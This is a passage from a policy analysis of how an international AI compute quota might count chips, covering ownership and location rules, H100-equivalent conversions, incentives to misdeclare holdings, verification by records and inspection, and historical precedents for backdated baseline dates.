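| The tenant's country | 400,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 500,000 |
| All three, fixed-total cap | 386,364 | 45,454 | 68,182 | 500,000 |
| All three, proportional freeze | 425,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 550,000 |

Under a fixed total, if all three parties count the data centre, the United States gets less quota than if it had given up its claim, because the other two claims dilute the quota on its remaining 800,000 chips. It should therefore prefer any single definition of a holding to none. Under a proportional freeze, counting the 50,000 chips three times raises the quota they bring from 25,000 to 75,000, and no party loses anything if the error goes uncorrected.

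People double-count chips even when they have nothing to gain. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its count for "Other" owners. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to its world total.

Counting by owner favours the United States, whose companies own many data centres abroad. It rewards changes in legal ownership as well as purchases of new chips. A company that rents its compute could buy the chips it already uses, without adding to the world's supply. If a company sold its chips to a foreign bank and leased them back, its country would lose quota even though the same people were running the same machines.

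Counting chips by location favours host countries, which can increase their holdings without buying any. Cheap electricity or a tax holiday may be enough to attract another country's chips before the count. A government could also tell its own companies to install their next chips at home. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the AI Diffusion Rule would have done something similar alongside its national limits, by requiring the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States.

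A definition of holdings based on use is the cheapest to exploit. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, leasing one for the month of the count costs about $1,800, while buying the same computing power in Nvidia's newest chips costs roughly $10,000. A one-month lease could earn the tenant years of quota. Owners would expect this and raise their rents, so much of the quota's value would go to the cloud companies. Averaging use over a year would make short leases nearly worthless for gaining quota, but auditors would have to read a year of contracts.

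### From purchase order to scrap

If deliveries keep growing at their recent rate, about 42 million H100-equivalents will be running at the start of 2027. Another 11 million will have been sold but not yet installed, and factories will be working on about 18 million more. Officials could therefore accurately report 42, 53 or 71 million, depending on whether they count uninstalled chips and chips still being made.

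Epoch AI uses the widest of these definitions in its data on the chip supply chain, counting chips that have shipped, are in inventory or are still being built. At the end of September 2025, for example, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had used logic wafers but no memory. Negotiators could give such chips partial credit, as the Washington conference did with unfinished warships. That would favour the companies with the biggest standing orders, nearly all of which are American.

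Counting orders as holdings would be a mistake. An order costs only a deposit until the chips arrive, and a customer worried about shortages may place the same order with two suppliers. The buyer can cancel after the count, so a total based on orders would be almost as easy to inflate as the oil reserves OPEC members report.

Counting only chips that are installed and powered would do the most to limit a late rush. Chips in a warehouse would not count, so a buyer would need a building and a grid connection, which can take more than a year. This definition would suit China, which is short of chips rather than electricity, and companies with finished data centres. A company whose chips were waiting for a power line would complain, with some justification, that it had bought them to use.

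The draft agreement by MIRI's Scher and colleagues does not exempt chips that are switched off. It also treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed, because somebody might repair it. That is sensible in a treaty where declaring a chip only brings restrictions. In a holdings-based quota, the same clause would create a market for broken chips. If a broken H100 earned its owner half a unit of quota, worth $9,000 to $24,000 in the earlier example, buyers would pay thousands of dollars for it.

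Old chips raise a milder version of this problem. Companies kept using earlier generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. An owner who would normally throw out a six-year-old chip would keep it until the count. Companies that built large data centres early, again mainly American ones, would gain the most. An age limit would prevent this, but it would also exclude some chips that are still useful.

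### Converting other chips into H100s

Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as a speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They accept that other features, such as memory, also matter, but think speed matters most overall. For some chips, a different measure would give a very different number of H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing speed, but it is 20% faster at inference, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in early 2025, or about 380,000 chips. That is 57,000 H100-equivalents by processing speed and 460,000 by inference speed. China would ask to count by inference speed and the United States by processing speed, and each would have a reasonable technical argument.

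The MIRI draft partly addresses this in its rule for monitoring clusters, which covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or total memory. Fourteen H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory threshold, although together they are only about as fast as two H100s. This either-or test works well for deciding where to send inspectors, but as a quota formula it would reward buying whichever chip was cheapest per unit of speed or memory.

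Small changes in a conversion rate can also be worth more than a factory's output. Suppose all of Google's compute, about a quarter of the world's, is in its own TPUs. If negotiators rated each TPU 10% higher, Google's share would rise from 25% to 26.8% without it buying any chips. On a world stock of 53 million H100-equivalents, that increase is nearly a million, more than Huawei is expected to make this year.

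Some sets of chips may be too small or scattered to be worth counting. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to coordinate rules on compute, recommends a broad register at the start, since officials can easily delete a chip later but would struggle to trace one they had left out. Scher and colleagues exclude sets of chips no larger than 16 H100-equivalents, to spare hobbyists. If a quota also counted only larger clusters, owners would have a reason to combine small sets before the count. The MIRI draft forbids owners to split clusters to avoid monitoring, or to combine small sets into a large cluster outside a declared facility. But with approval, they could move small sets into a declared facility, where a quota would count them.

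### Declaring too much and declaring too little

A party that wants a large quota gains by declaring more chips. But once the agreement limits how parties may use declared chips, a party also gains by declaring fewer. In the earlier notation, g is the quota that one more counted chip brings and v is the value of a unit of quota. Leaving a real chip out of the declaration costs its owner gv. If inspectors never find the chip, however, the owner can run it outside the cap, which is worth about v. With D as the expected penalty, leaving it out pays when

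D < (1 − g)v.

Declaring a chip that does not exist pays when gv is greater than the expected penalty for inventing one.

In the example with holders of 90 and 10 chips and a fixed-total cap of 50, g was 0.05 for the large holder and 0.45 for the small one. The large holder would leave a chip out unless the expected penalty was at least 0.95v, while an expected penalty of 0.55v would be enough to deter the small holder. Inventing a chip is worth nine times as much to the small holder. The formula therefore implies that the United States would be more tempted to declare too little and China to declare too much, which is the reverse of what most Americans would probably expect. The United States is also more likely to be caught, because it has a free press and listed companies that publish their accounts, so its D is higher.

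Under a freeze at present levels, g is one, and no party gains by leaving chips out. Overstatement should be the main problem in that case, and also when the limits on use begin years after the count or inspectors work from a different list. Understatement should become the main problem when the cap is tight, or when a government has chips doing military work that it would never show to foreigners. The same government might do both, overrating its ordinary chips and leaving out its most sensitive ones.

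If the same register is used for setting quotas and monitoring chips, a country's temptation to overstate its holdings works against its temptation to hide them. In the MIRI draft, inspectors will later expect to find and monitor every chip a country lists, so a country that padded its list would have to produce the missing chips or explain where they had gone.

Auditors are also much better at catching invented chips than hidden ones. They can ask to see any chip on a list, but they would have to search everywhere to establish that a country has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. This is fairly good news for a quota based on existing holdings, which rewards overstating them. Because invented chips are easier to catch, parties wanting a higher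 count would probably put more effort into favourable definitions and real purchases.

### Serial numbers, sales records and inspectors

Counting each chip only once requires a number on it that nobody can easily change. Manufacturers already give most AI chips serial numbers. The chips also carry an electronic identifier that the factory writes into the silicon, and Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this identifier is very hard to alter. If TSMC does have a record of all AI chips, an auditor could compare each country's register with it and see that the Malaysian data centre appeared three times. Chips from China's own factories would need a similar list from SMIC.

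Sales records link chips to their buyers, past and present. Without access to these records, outsiders have to estimate who owns the chips, as Epoch AI does from analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures. Its separate public list of clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025, including 43% of Meta's but about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for China. Auditors who could read the companies' books would do far better. But a sales record identifies the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. Sellers can check a customer's stated business against corporate filings, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that this pre-export screening cannot serve as continuing monitoring.

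Inspectors can fill some of that gap without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. Scher and colleagues set out a timetable and rate how useful each kind of evidence would be to foreign inspectors.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Satellite images and power data | Sales and supply records | Inspections |
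|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | Little use | Very useful | Very useful |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | Little use | Very useful | Somewhat useful |

The draft agreement's text is stricter than the timetable. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster over 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility, and submit a register of the chips. The register would list their location, type, number, and connections, along with serial numbers where available. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The two deadlines conflict for the smallest clusters, though these contain few of the world's chips.

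At the recent rate of growth, the world's stock of chips would rise from 53 million H100-equivalents to about 73 million during a 120-day count. Negotiators would have to choose a single cutoff date and use delivery records to work out what each country held on that day. Otherwise, the country inspected last would get credit for four months of extra deliveries. To track later additions, the draft would have monitors follow new chips from memory and logic production through installation, and would halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

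Power data are a useful cross-check on reported holdings, but with a wide margin of error. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The same power could run roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as many H100-equivalents if the chips were from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Auditors also can't use power data to detect chips in storage, because those chips draw no power.

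### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods on a four-step scale, from ready to use now to speculative. It rates cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring as ready. Billing records would help if holdings were defined by use, since they show who rented which chips and for how long, but they do not cover companies that run their own chips. Meters built into chips to count operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years before enough chips have them.

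Ansari concludes that the methods treaties need most are the least mature. This is a bigger problem for agreements about what chips are doing than for agreements about how many there are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute and its rough location as verifiable today or soon. The experts it cites disagree about hardware that could satisfy rival governments. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible. A quota based on chips held could therefore start years before one based on metered operations.

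Plan A's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips rests on similar evidence. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate is meant to hold for each country separately, which would be hard to achieve in China. At the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, so investigators could miss only 30,000. By the middle estimate, about 660,000 had been smuggled in, so investigators would have to find at least 95% of those even if they found all the others.

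Customer records are weakest for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of its middle estimate. The deal in AI Futures Project's *Plan A* comes in 2029, when today's smuggled chips will be a smaller part of China's stock, but 98.5% still looks optimistic without the Chinese government's help. A holdings-based quota would at least give Beijing a reason to help, since each smuggled chip it declared would raise its share. Under *Plan A* or the MIRI draft, declaring a chip would bring inspections but no quota.

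## Would counting chips at a past date prevent the rush?

Negotiators could divide a cap by the chips each party held on a date that had passed before anyone expected the rule. New purchases can't change past holdings, so a backdated baseline removes the reward for buying more, as long as buyers believe the negotiators will keep to it. Governments have used past dates to divide pollution permits and fishing rights, and to decide which countries may have nuclear weapons. Governments kept to most of these dates, but one took more than twelve years and two lawsuits to settle, and Brazil pardoned landowners who had broken an earlier rule.

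### How firmly buyers must believe in the date

Let p be the probability, in a buyer's view, that late chips will count after all. The expected reward for a late chip is then p times what it would be without the date. In the example with holders of 90 and 10 chips, an extra chip brought the small holder quota worth 1.8c, where c is the chip's net cost. So the small holder still rushes if

p × 1.8c > c,

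which means if p is above about 0.56. Under the proportional freeze, where an extra chip brought either holder 2c, the threshold is 0.5.

A past counting date makes the rush smaller even if holders doubt that it will be used. The small holder would buy until it had about 44 chips if it was sure that they would all count. If the probability p that they would count was 0.8, it would stop at 30, and if p was 0.6, it would stop at 14.

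These figures assume that a unit of quota is worth four times the net cost of a chip. A government that thinks its security depends on its share might value a unit at 20c. The small holder would then gain 9c from an extra chip and would buy one unless p was below 0.11. The date therefore has to be more believable when the parties care more about the result.

The risk of idle chips, by contrast, discourages buying. In the earlier example, a buyer under a freeze received long-lasting quota worth $24,000 but lost $18,000 because the chip sat idle. If the quota arrives only with probability p, buying is profitable only when p is above 0.75. If everyone trusts the cutoff date, someone who buys after it gets no quota and may have to switch the chip off.

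Buyers who doubt that negotiators will keep the date can also make it harder to keep, because they go on buying chips. Negotiators can easily keep the date if hardly anyone buys after it, but if one country has doubled its stock since then, keeping the date means asking that country to leave half its chips idle, and it may refuse to sign.

### Dates that held

| Rule | When governments adopted it | Date or period that counts | Gap |
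|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | Before 1 January 1967 | 18 months |
| US sulphur dioxide market | November 1990 | 1985–87 | 3 years |
| US Pacific whiting quotas (boats) | Late 2010 | 1994–2003 | 7 years |
| Brazil's Forest Code | May 2012 | Before 22 July 2008 | 4 years |
| EU deforestation regulation | May 2023 | After 31 December 2020 | 2½ years |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The date probably prevented few tests before the signing, because hardly any other country was close to one. It mattered later, when India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and none of them became a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India did get some of the benefits of that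 status in 2008, when the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their restrictions on civil nuclear trade. A country that holds out for long enough may therefore win concessions even if the date never moves.

The EU's deforestation regulation bans the sale of beef, soya, coffee and several other products from land deforested after 2020. The EU postponed enforcement in 2024 and again in 2025 but kept the cut-off date. A chip treaty should likewise name a calendar date. If it instead counted the chips held "twelve months before the treaty enters into force", every delay would allow more late purchases to count.

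The American sulphur dioxide market is the closest precedent for a quota. Congress created it in November 1990 and gave power stations allowances based on their average fuel use from 1985 to 1987. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines this baseline using figures from a form that the Department of Energy already collected. In the first phase, a generating unit received allowances for about 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of baseline fuel. A generating unit that had burned 20 trillion British thermal units a year got 25,000 one-ton allowances. Burning another trillion in 1987 would have earned it about 400 more allowances a year, but burning the extra fuel in 1989, when the government proposed the market, would have earned none under this formula.

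Congress did make an exception for recent growth. According to the EPA, the American environmental regulator, power stations whose use had risen over the previous five years received bonus allowances. Those five years ran past 1987, so some late increases counted, but companies could hardly have planned for this because the bonus was introduced in the same law as the allowances themselves.

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested whether coal suppliers rushed to sell more between the passing of the law and the start of the market in 1995, before the limits reduced demand. The price of coal for immediate delivery was 9% lower in 1990–92 than in the three years before. But the power stations that faced the first limits did not generally burn more coal than other stations, and they switched to coal with less sulphur. The exception was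 stations that bought more than 40% of their coal on the open market, which increased their use by roughly 15% relative to the other first-phase stations.

This fits the idea that companies don't rush when the baseline years are over, but the date may not be the reason. Di Maria and colleagues point out that many of the stations were already running at nearly full capacity, and most bought their coal under long contracts. The study also shows a motive that backdating doesn't remove. If Nvidia expected a cap to reduce its future sales, it could cut prices and sell more chips beforehand, and some customers would buy them because of the lower price. That seems unlikely during a shortage, but it could happen in a weaker market.

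### Control dates in American fisheries

When American fisheries managers start to consider quotas, they often announce a "control date". Fish that a boat lands after that date might not count towards its share. The announcement is a warning and doesn't commit the managers to anything.

The best-documented case is Pacific whiting, a fish caught off Washington, Oregon and California. The regional council began work on quotas in September 2003 and chose 6 November as the control date. Finishing the scheme took seven years and about 60 meetings, which are listed in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Whiting Catch Shares Reallocation* (2012). When the quotas began in January 2011, boats' shares reflected their catches from 1994 to 2003.

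Several companies that had fished much more since 2003 sued. *Pacific Dawn, LLC v. Pritzker* (2013), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute. In December 2011 the court ruled against the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal agency in charge, because it had not explained its exceptions to the 2003 cutoff. The agency had stopped counting at 2003 for boats but at 2004 for fish processors, and it had considered catches up to 2006 for some overfished species. American law also required it to consider "current" harvests, which gave the companies a basis for their challenge.

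The agency and the council then spent a year studying later periods. A period from 2000 to 2010 would have moved 17.4% of the quota for boats that deliver to shore, worth about $3.7 million. They kept the original dates, and NMFS cited the purpose of the 2003 control date as one of its most important reasons. The district court accepted this in December 2013, and an appeals court agreed in 2016, according to Justia's *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Pritzker* (2016).

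The date was kept in the end, but a skipper deciding how much to fish in 2005 could not have known that it would be, and in early 2012 a change must have looked quite likely. Chip buyers would face the same uncertainty during long negotiations. The case also suggests that each exception, even one that is sensible by itself, makes a date easier to challenge.

It is much less clear whether the control date slowed fishing. Using later periods would have changed the quota of 65 permits, and only six of those had no qualifying whiting catch by the end of 2003. That suggests there were few newcomers, but boats already needed one of a limited number of permits, so few could have entered anyway. The companies that sued had clearly not limited their fishing. Nobody seems to have estimated how much more the fleet would have fished without the control date.

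Other councils have been less firm. The National Academies heard testimony that changes to control dates had rewarded speculators in the halibut, sablefish and surf-clam fisheries. According to NOAA Fisheries, managers rarely withdraw a control date but sometimes update one. For example, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of Control Dates for PFMC Fisheries* (2024) records a new date of 23 June 2014 for boats that catch fish in large drifting nets. Updating a date may be fair to people who entered the fishery years after the old one, but it leads fishermen elsewhere to expect another update. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2013), which took part in the whiting case, argued that fishermen who doubt a control date have a reason to fish harder.

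### Brazil's pardon

Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners to keep part of their land under native vegetation, up to 80% in the Amazon forest. Many cleared more than the law allowed. In May 2012 Brazil replaced the code and excused owners from fines for illegal clearing before 22 July 2008 if they registered their land and joined a programme to bring it within the new rules. Many small owners no longer had to replant the native vegetation their land lacked. Britaldo Soares-Filho and his colleagues estimated in 2014 that the new code reduced the area owners had to restore from 50 million hectares to 21 million.

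An owner who had obeyed the old law had given up years of crops or cattle, while a neighbour who had broken it could often keep using the cleared land. This suggested that clearing first and waiting for a pardon could be profitable. However, the pardon had a backdated limit, so it did not cover illegal clearing from 2009 to 2012, while Congress was debating the new code. Landowners who wanted to clear more therefore had to guess whether a later government would move the date.

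They had some reason to think so. A 2009 law let people who had occupied public land in the Amazon before December 2004 apply to own it, and a 2017 law moved the general cut-off to July 2008. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 4,600 square kilometres in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2021. Weaker enforcement probably explains much of that increase, so the figures don't show how much these laws added.

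A country with a large stock of chips acquired after the cutoff date would be in a similar position to those landowners. Its data centres would already be running, other countries would want it to sign, and letting the chips count would be the easiest way to persuade it.

### Old records and unfilled orders

An inspector can count the chips in a building today but needs records to know what was there eighteen months ago. The sulphur dioxide law avoided most of this problem because fuel records already existed. European governments had to ask factories for figures when they set up their carbon market. Chips fall between these two cases because sales records are good for most chips but weak for smuggled ones.

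The date of manufacture would help, because nobody could have held a chip before the factory made it. But a chip made in 2025 might have reached China in 2025 or 2027, and the silicon would look the same, so China could claim that all its smuggled chips had arrived in time. Backdating the count would move some of the effort from buying chips to arguing about old paperwork. That is still an improvement, because a false invoice doesn't use up memory or factory capacity.

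Some parties would also argue that the chosen date was unfair to them, perhaps because a data centre was closed for repairs. Harrison, Radov and Klevnas (2007), in *Allocation and Related Issues for Post-2012 Phases of the EU ETS*, note that adjusting for unrepresentative periods requires much more data and a procedure for judging applications. The American law let officials adjust for long shutdowns and accidents. It gave them until the end of 1991 to correct errors in the second-phase data, and companies could not challenge those corrections in court. A chip treaty could set a similar deadline and give the final decision to a panel approved in advance by both sides.

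Companies with binding orders have a stronger complaint. If the date were 1 January 2027, many of the about 18 million H100-equivalents then in production would be for customers who had signed contracts months earlier. Those customers had not bought early to get more quota. The sulphur dioxide law treated construction of a new power station as begun once the owner signed a binding contract to build it.

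Negotiators could make a narrow exception for chips that were already in production under a signed contract and shipped within four months. Since most of these chips would be for American companies, China would want something in return.

### Would governments have to pay?

A backdated baseline uses past holdings to decide how many chips each party may run in future. It is less retroactive than it sounds, because it doesn't make past purchases illegal or take chips away, but owners can still lose a lot of money. At recent growth rates, buyers would acquire about 32 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2027, for roughly $320 billion. If a treaty announced that July left all of those chips out of the baseline, their owners would sue.

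Fishing companies have little basis for such claims because, according to the National Academies, American law treats a fishing quota as a privilege that the government may change without owing compensation. Chips, however, are private property, which the US Constitution protects. When a government restricts the use of property without seizing it, American courts consider how much the rule interferes with what the owner reasonably expected when investing. So a company that bought chips after a public warning would have a weaker case than one that bought them before.

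Compensation could also restart the rush. If governments promised to refund the full price of any chip that didn't count, a late buyer would gain if the date moved and lose almost nothing if it didn't. Even a very small p would then justify buying. Governments could avoid this by compensating only for chips bought or ordered before the public warning.

### Newcomers and leaders

A company that starts after the baseline date has no holdings to count. Negotiators could reserve some quota for newcomers, as European governments did for new factories, but Harrison and colleagues point out that a reserve leaves less for existing companies. With a cap of 50 and a reserve of 5%, a company with 90 chips would get 42.75 instead of 45, and a company with 10 would get 4.75 instead of 5. If the treaty distributed the reserve according to how many chips newcomers had bought, they would rush to buy chips,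 and existing companies would set up subsidiaries that looked new. Selling the reserve at auction would avoid both problems.

Backdating can also reward companies that have left the industry. The whiting companies complained that 34 inactive permits had received a windfall, Courthouse News reported. The fisheries agency replied that most of their owners were still fishing, with other permits or in other waters. It found only nine permits, with about 1% of the quota, whose owners seemed to have stopped fishing altogether. A chip treaty would have the same problem if a cloud company had sold its data centres after the count date. The seller would hold the quota for chips that the buyer now owned. The buyer could purchase that quota, but the seller would then be paid for leaving.

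A past date favours whoever was ahead at the time, which means the United States. Yet an early date would probably suit China better than a late one, because export controls are shrinking its share. China's share is expected to fall from 10% to about 6% during 2027, which would cut its quota from 5 million to about 3 million H100-equivalents under a fixed-total cap of 50 million. Fast-growing companies would lose most from an early date. If quotas were based on the chips each company used, a count at the end of 2024 would have given OpenAI about a third less than a count at the end of 2025.

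### Buying before a date that people guess

If buyers expect negotiators to choose a past date, some may buy chips years before the talks begin. The same calculation applies, with p as the probability that the chosen date will fall after the purchase. Suppose the small holder thinks the date is equally likely to be the end of any of the next eight quarters. A chip bought today will certainly count, while one bought a year from now has a 50% chance of counting. The small holder therefore buys heavily at first and stops after about a year.

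This early rush disappears if the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the date has already passed. For a chip bought today, p is then at most 0.5, below the 0.56 that the small holder needs. If negotiators are known for choosing early dates, they don't have to keep people from guessing the date.

The end of June 2026 would be a reasonable choice for a treaty negotiated now. Employees of the leading developers, and then the heads of several AI companies, called publicly for a slowdown just after that date, so few companies would have been buying chips before it to raise their quota. But it would not remain a good choice for long. Chipmakers had sold about 33 million H100-equivalents by then, and at recent growth rates the total will be more than ten times as large by the end of 2028. A treaty signed at that point would base quotas on less than a tenth of the chips sold. Companies that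 had grown since June 2026 would have a fair complaint and a lot of bargaining power, and the date would be more likely to change with each year that passed.

### Early notice or a sudden freeze

Negotiators could announce a provisional date at the start of the talks, as American fishing councils do. The safest choice is a date that has just passed. In February 2013 the council responsible for Alaska decided to develop quotas for boats that trawl the western Gulf of Alaska. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2013), the control date was 1 March, when boats would normally have finished most of that year's fishing. The government published it on 21 March. Nobody could rush to beat the date because it had already passed, and fishermen could have been unaware of it for only twenty days.

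National Fisherman's *New England Council asks NMFS for Northern Gulf of Maine scallop permits* reported that the council had publicly asked for a control date that would take effect only when the government published it, perhaps not until March. The delay gave speculators who read the news time to qualify. A leaked plan for a chip count would give chip buyers the same opportunity.

The drawback of early notice is that it makes a quota look more likely. Suppose buyers saw a 5% chance of a freeze before the notice and expected all their chips to count under it. After the notice, they see a 50% chance of a freeze and, if it happens, a 30% chance that late chips will count. The chance that a new chip earns quota rises from 5% to 15%, but the risk that it sits idle rises tenfold. In the dollar example, a buyer who expected to gain $300 on a chip before the notice would expect to lose $5,400 afterwards.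 The notice therefore still discourages buying, unless the treaty promises that no existing chips will sit idle.

Secrecy followed by a sudden freeze would work better if everyone could keep the secret. Even American export controls, which one government could write alone, often leaked to newspapers months in advance. The governments that knew about a planned chip quota would include those with the most to gain from buying chips before it took effect. China could tell its companies to stockpile without explaining why. Companies that didn't know about the plan would also have the strongest claims to compensation, because they would have had no warning.

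The United States and China could jointly announce a date before agreeing on anything else, and without promising that a quota would follow. Under a fixed-total cap, counting chips bought after that date would reduce the quota of whichever country had bought fewer of them, giving that country a reason to oppose a change. Several fishing companies joined the whiting case to defend the 2003 date for much the same reason. Under a proportional freeze, the date would be easier to abandon, because both countries could get larger quotas by agreeing to count the chips they bought after it.

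## Can late purchases be discounted, or holdings be given less weight?

A past cutoff date gives no weight to chips bought after it, a rule that is hard to maintain once most of the world's chips are late purchases. Negotiators could instead count late chips at less than full weight, or count every chip in full but base only part of the quota on chips. Either method makes a last-minute purchase less rewarding. Under a fixed-total cap, though, discounting late chips reduces that reward much less than it seems to, because most of the other parties' chips are late and therefore discounted too.

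### The break-even weight

Suppose each chip counts with a weight w between zero and one, which falls the later its owner bought it. An extra chip then brings w times the quota it would otherwise bring, so buying for the count pays when

w × (C/K)(1 − s) × v > c under a fixed-total cap, and
w × γ × v > c under a proportional freeze.

The highest weight that doesn't set off a rush is therefore

w = cK ÷ (vC(1 − s)) under a fixed-total cap, and
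w = c ÷ (vγ) under a proportional freeze.

In the example with holders of 90 and 10 chips, C is 50 and v is 4c. Under the fixed total, the small holder's break-even weight is 100 ÷ (4 × 50 × 0.9), or about 0.56. The large holder's is 5, so it wouldn't rush even if late chips counted in full. Under the freeze, the break-even weight is 0.5 for both holders. The 0.56 and 0.5 are also the thresholds for p, the chance that a past date fails, because a chip that is certain to count for half is worth as much on average as one with an even chance of counting in full.

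A weight slightly above the break-even weight does little harm. At a weight of 0.6, the small holder buys six or seven chips, compared with 34 at full weight. Misjudging v, the value a government places on a unit of quota, is more serious. If that value is 20c, the break-even weight is only about 0.1 under either rule.

Buyers may also expect negotiators to drop the discount later. If the chance of that is p, a late chip has an expected weight of w + p(1 − w). The small holder then stays out only if p is below about 0.37 when w is 0.3, or below about 0.56 under a complete cut-off, where w is 0. But late buyers who get 30% credit have less to gain from overturning the rule than those who get none, so p may well be lower with a discount than with a cut-off.

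A discount can't stop every extra purchase, because c is close to zero for many companies and any positive weight will make them buy slightly more.

### When most chips are late

The break-even formula assumes that few chips have a reduced weight. If many do, the discount also shrinks the total by which everyone's holdings are divided. Write w̄ for the average weight of all the chips in the count. Under a fixed total, an extra chip brings

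(w ÷ w̄) × (C/K)(1 − s),

where s is now the party's share of the weighted total. A late chip loses quota only to the extent that its weight is below average.

At recent growth rates, the world's stock would rise from 53 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 to 342 million at the end of 2028. If the 289 million newer chips counted at half weight, the average weight would be 0.58, and a late chip would still bring its owner 87% as much quota as with no discount. To halve the reward for buying late, negotiators would have to set the weight at about 0.13. Under a proportional freeze, half weight would be enough, because each party's quota depends only on its own chips.

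### Four ways to count the same purchases

A hypothetical company holds 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, when governments announce that they will negotiate a quota. It buys 150,000 more in 2027 and another 500,000 in 2028, including a final 100,000 that it buys only to raise its count. Inspectors count its chips on 31 December 2028.

A sharp cut-off counts only what the company had at the end of 2026. The sliding scale here counts 2027 purchases at half weight and 2028 purchases at a quarter. The average uses holdings at the ends of 2026, 2027 and 2028. The growth ceiling lets a company's counted holdings at most double each year.

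| Rule | Counted holdings | Added by one more chip bought in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 750,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharp cut-off | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliding scale | 300,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Three-year average | 366,667 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Growth ceiling | 400,000 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under a freeze with a break-even weight of 0.5, the sliding scale and the average both make purchases in 2028 unprofitable. But the average gives chips bought in 2027 a weight well above 0.5, so the rush comes a year earlier. An average that starts before the announcement works better. If it covered year-end holdings from 2024 to 2028, a chip bought in 2027 would count in only two of the five years, giving it a weight of 0.4, which is below break-even.

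When the total quota is fixed, both rules are weaker than the table suggests. If the whole industry grows at its recent rate, a chip bought in 2028 brings its owner about 59% as much quota under the sliding scale as under a plain count, and about 64% as much under the average. A chip bought in 2027 brings more than under a plain count, by 17% under the sliding scale and 29% under the average, because most of the competing chips arrive in 2028 with lower weights. Averaging each party's share of the world's chips, instead of its number of chips, would lower the 2028 figure to a third, but a 2027 chip would still bring more quota than under a plain count.

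Some European baselines left out a plant's highest or lowest year, and Harrison and colleagues list this as a possible refinement. A factory's highest year can come at any time, but if a company's chip stock grows every year, its highest year is always the last, so dropping that year only moves the count to an earlier date.

The growth ceiling treats late purchases most severely, but only if it is low. With the industry growing about 2.5-fold a year, almost every company would exceed a ceiling of twice its holdings at the end of 2026. If all of them did, each company's share of the quota would match its share of chips on that date, as if later purchases had not been counted at all. A ceiling of three times would let the company in the example count up to 900,000 chips, so its extra 100,000 would earn full quota. To stop a rush without penalising ordinary growth, negotiators would have to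 know how much each company would have bought anyway.

A ceiling also makes the starting figure very valuable under a freeze, because every chip held at the end of 2026 can raise the final count by four. Anyone who saw the rule coming would rush to buy chips before that date. Afterward, fast growers would seek to merge with slow growers that had unused room under their ceilings.

### Late starters, replacements and resale

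A discount affects new companies as well as those that are stockpiling. Take a start-up that opens in 2027, buys 100,000 H100-equivalents that year and another 300,000 in 2028, and uses them all for paying customers. The sharp cut-off counts none of its chips. The growth ceiling also counts none, because twice its starting holdings of zero is still zero. A minimum allowance for every newcomer would avoid this, but existing companies would then set up newcomers of their own. The sliding scale counts 125,000 of the start-up's chips, and the average counts 167,000. Its count is then 42% of the established company's under the sliding scale and 45% under the average, compared with 53% under a plain count. That reduction seems tolerable.

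European governments let factories apply for adjustments if their capacity had changed a lot during the baseline years. Nearly every AI company would qualify for a similar adjustment, so allowing one would undo the discount on late purchases.

Replacing old chips is a problem mainly under the sliding scale. If a company scraps 100,000 old H100s in 2028 and buys new chips with the same total computing power, the new chips count as only 25,000 H100s. The company would do better to keep the old ones until after the count. Replacement doesn't affect the average or the ceiling, which depend only on total holdings. It doesn't affect the cut-off either, as long as the company doesn't have to still own the chips it held on that date.

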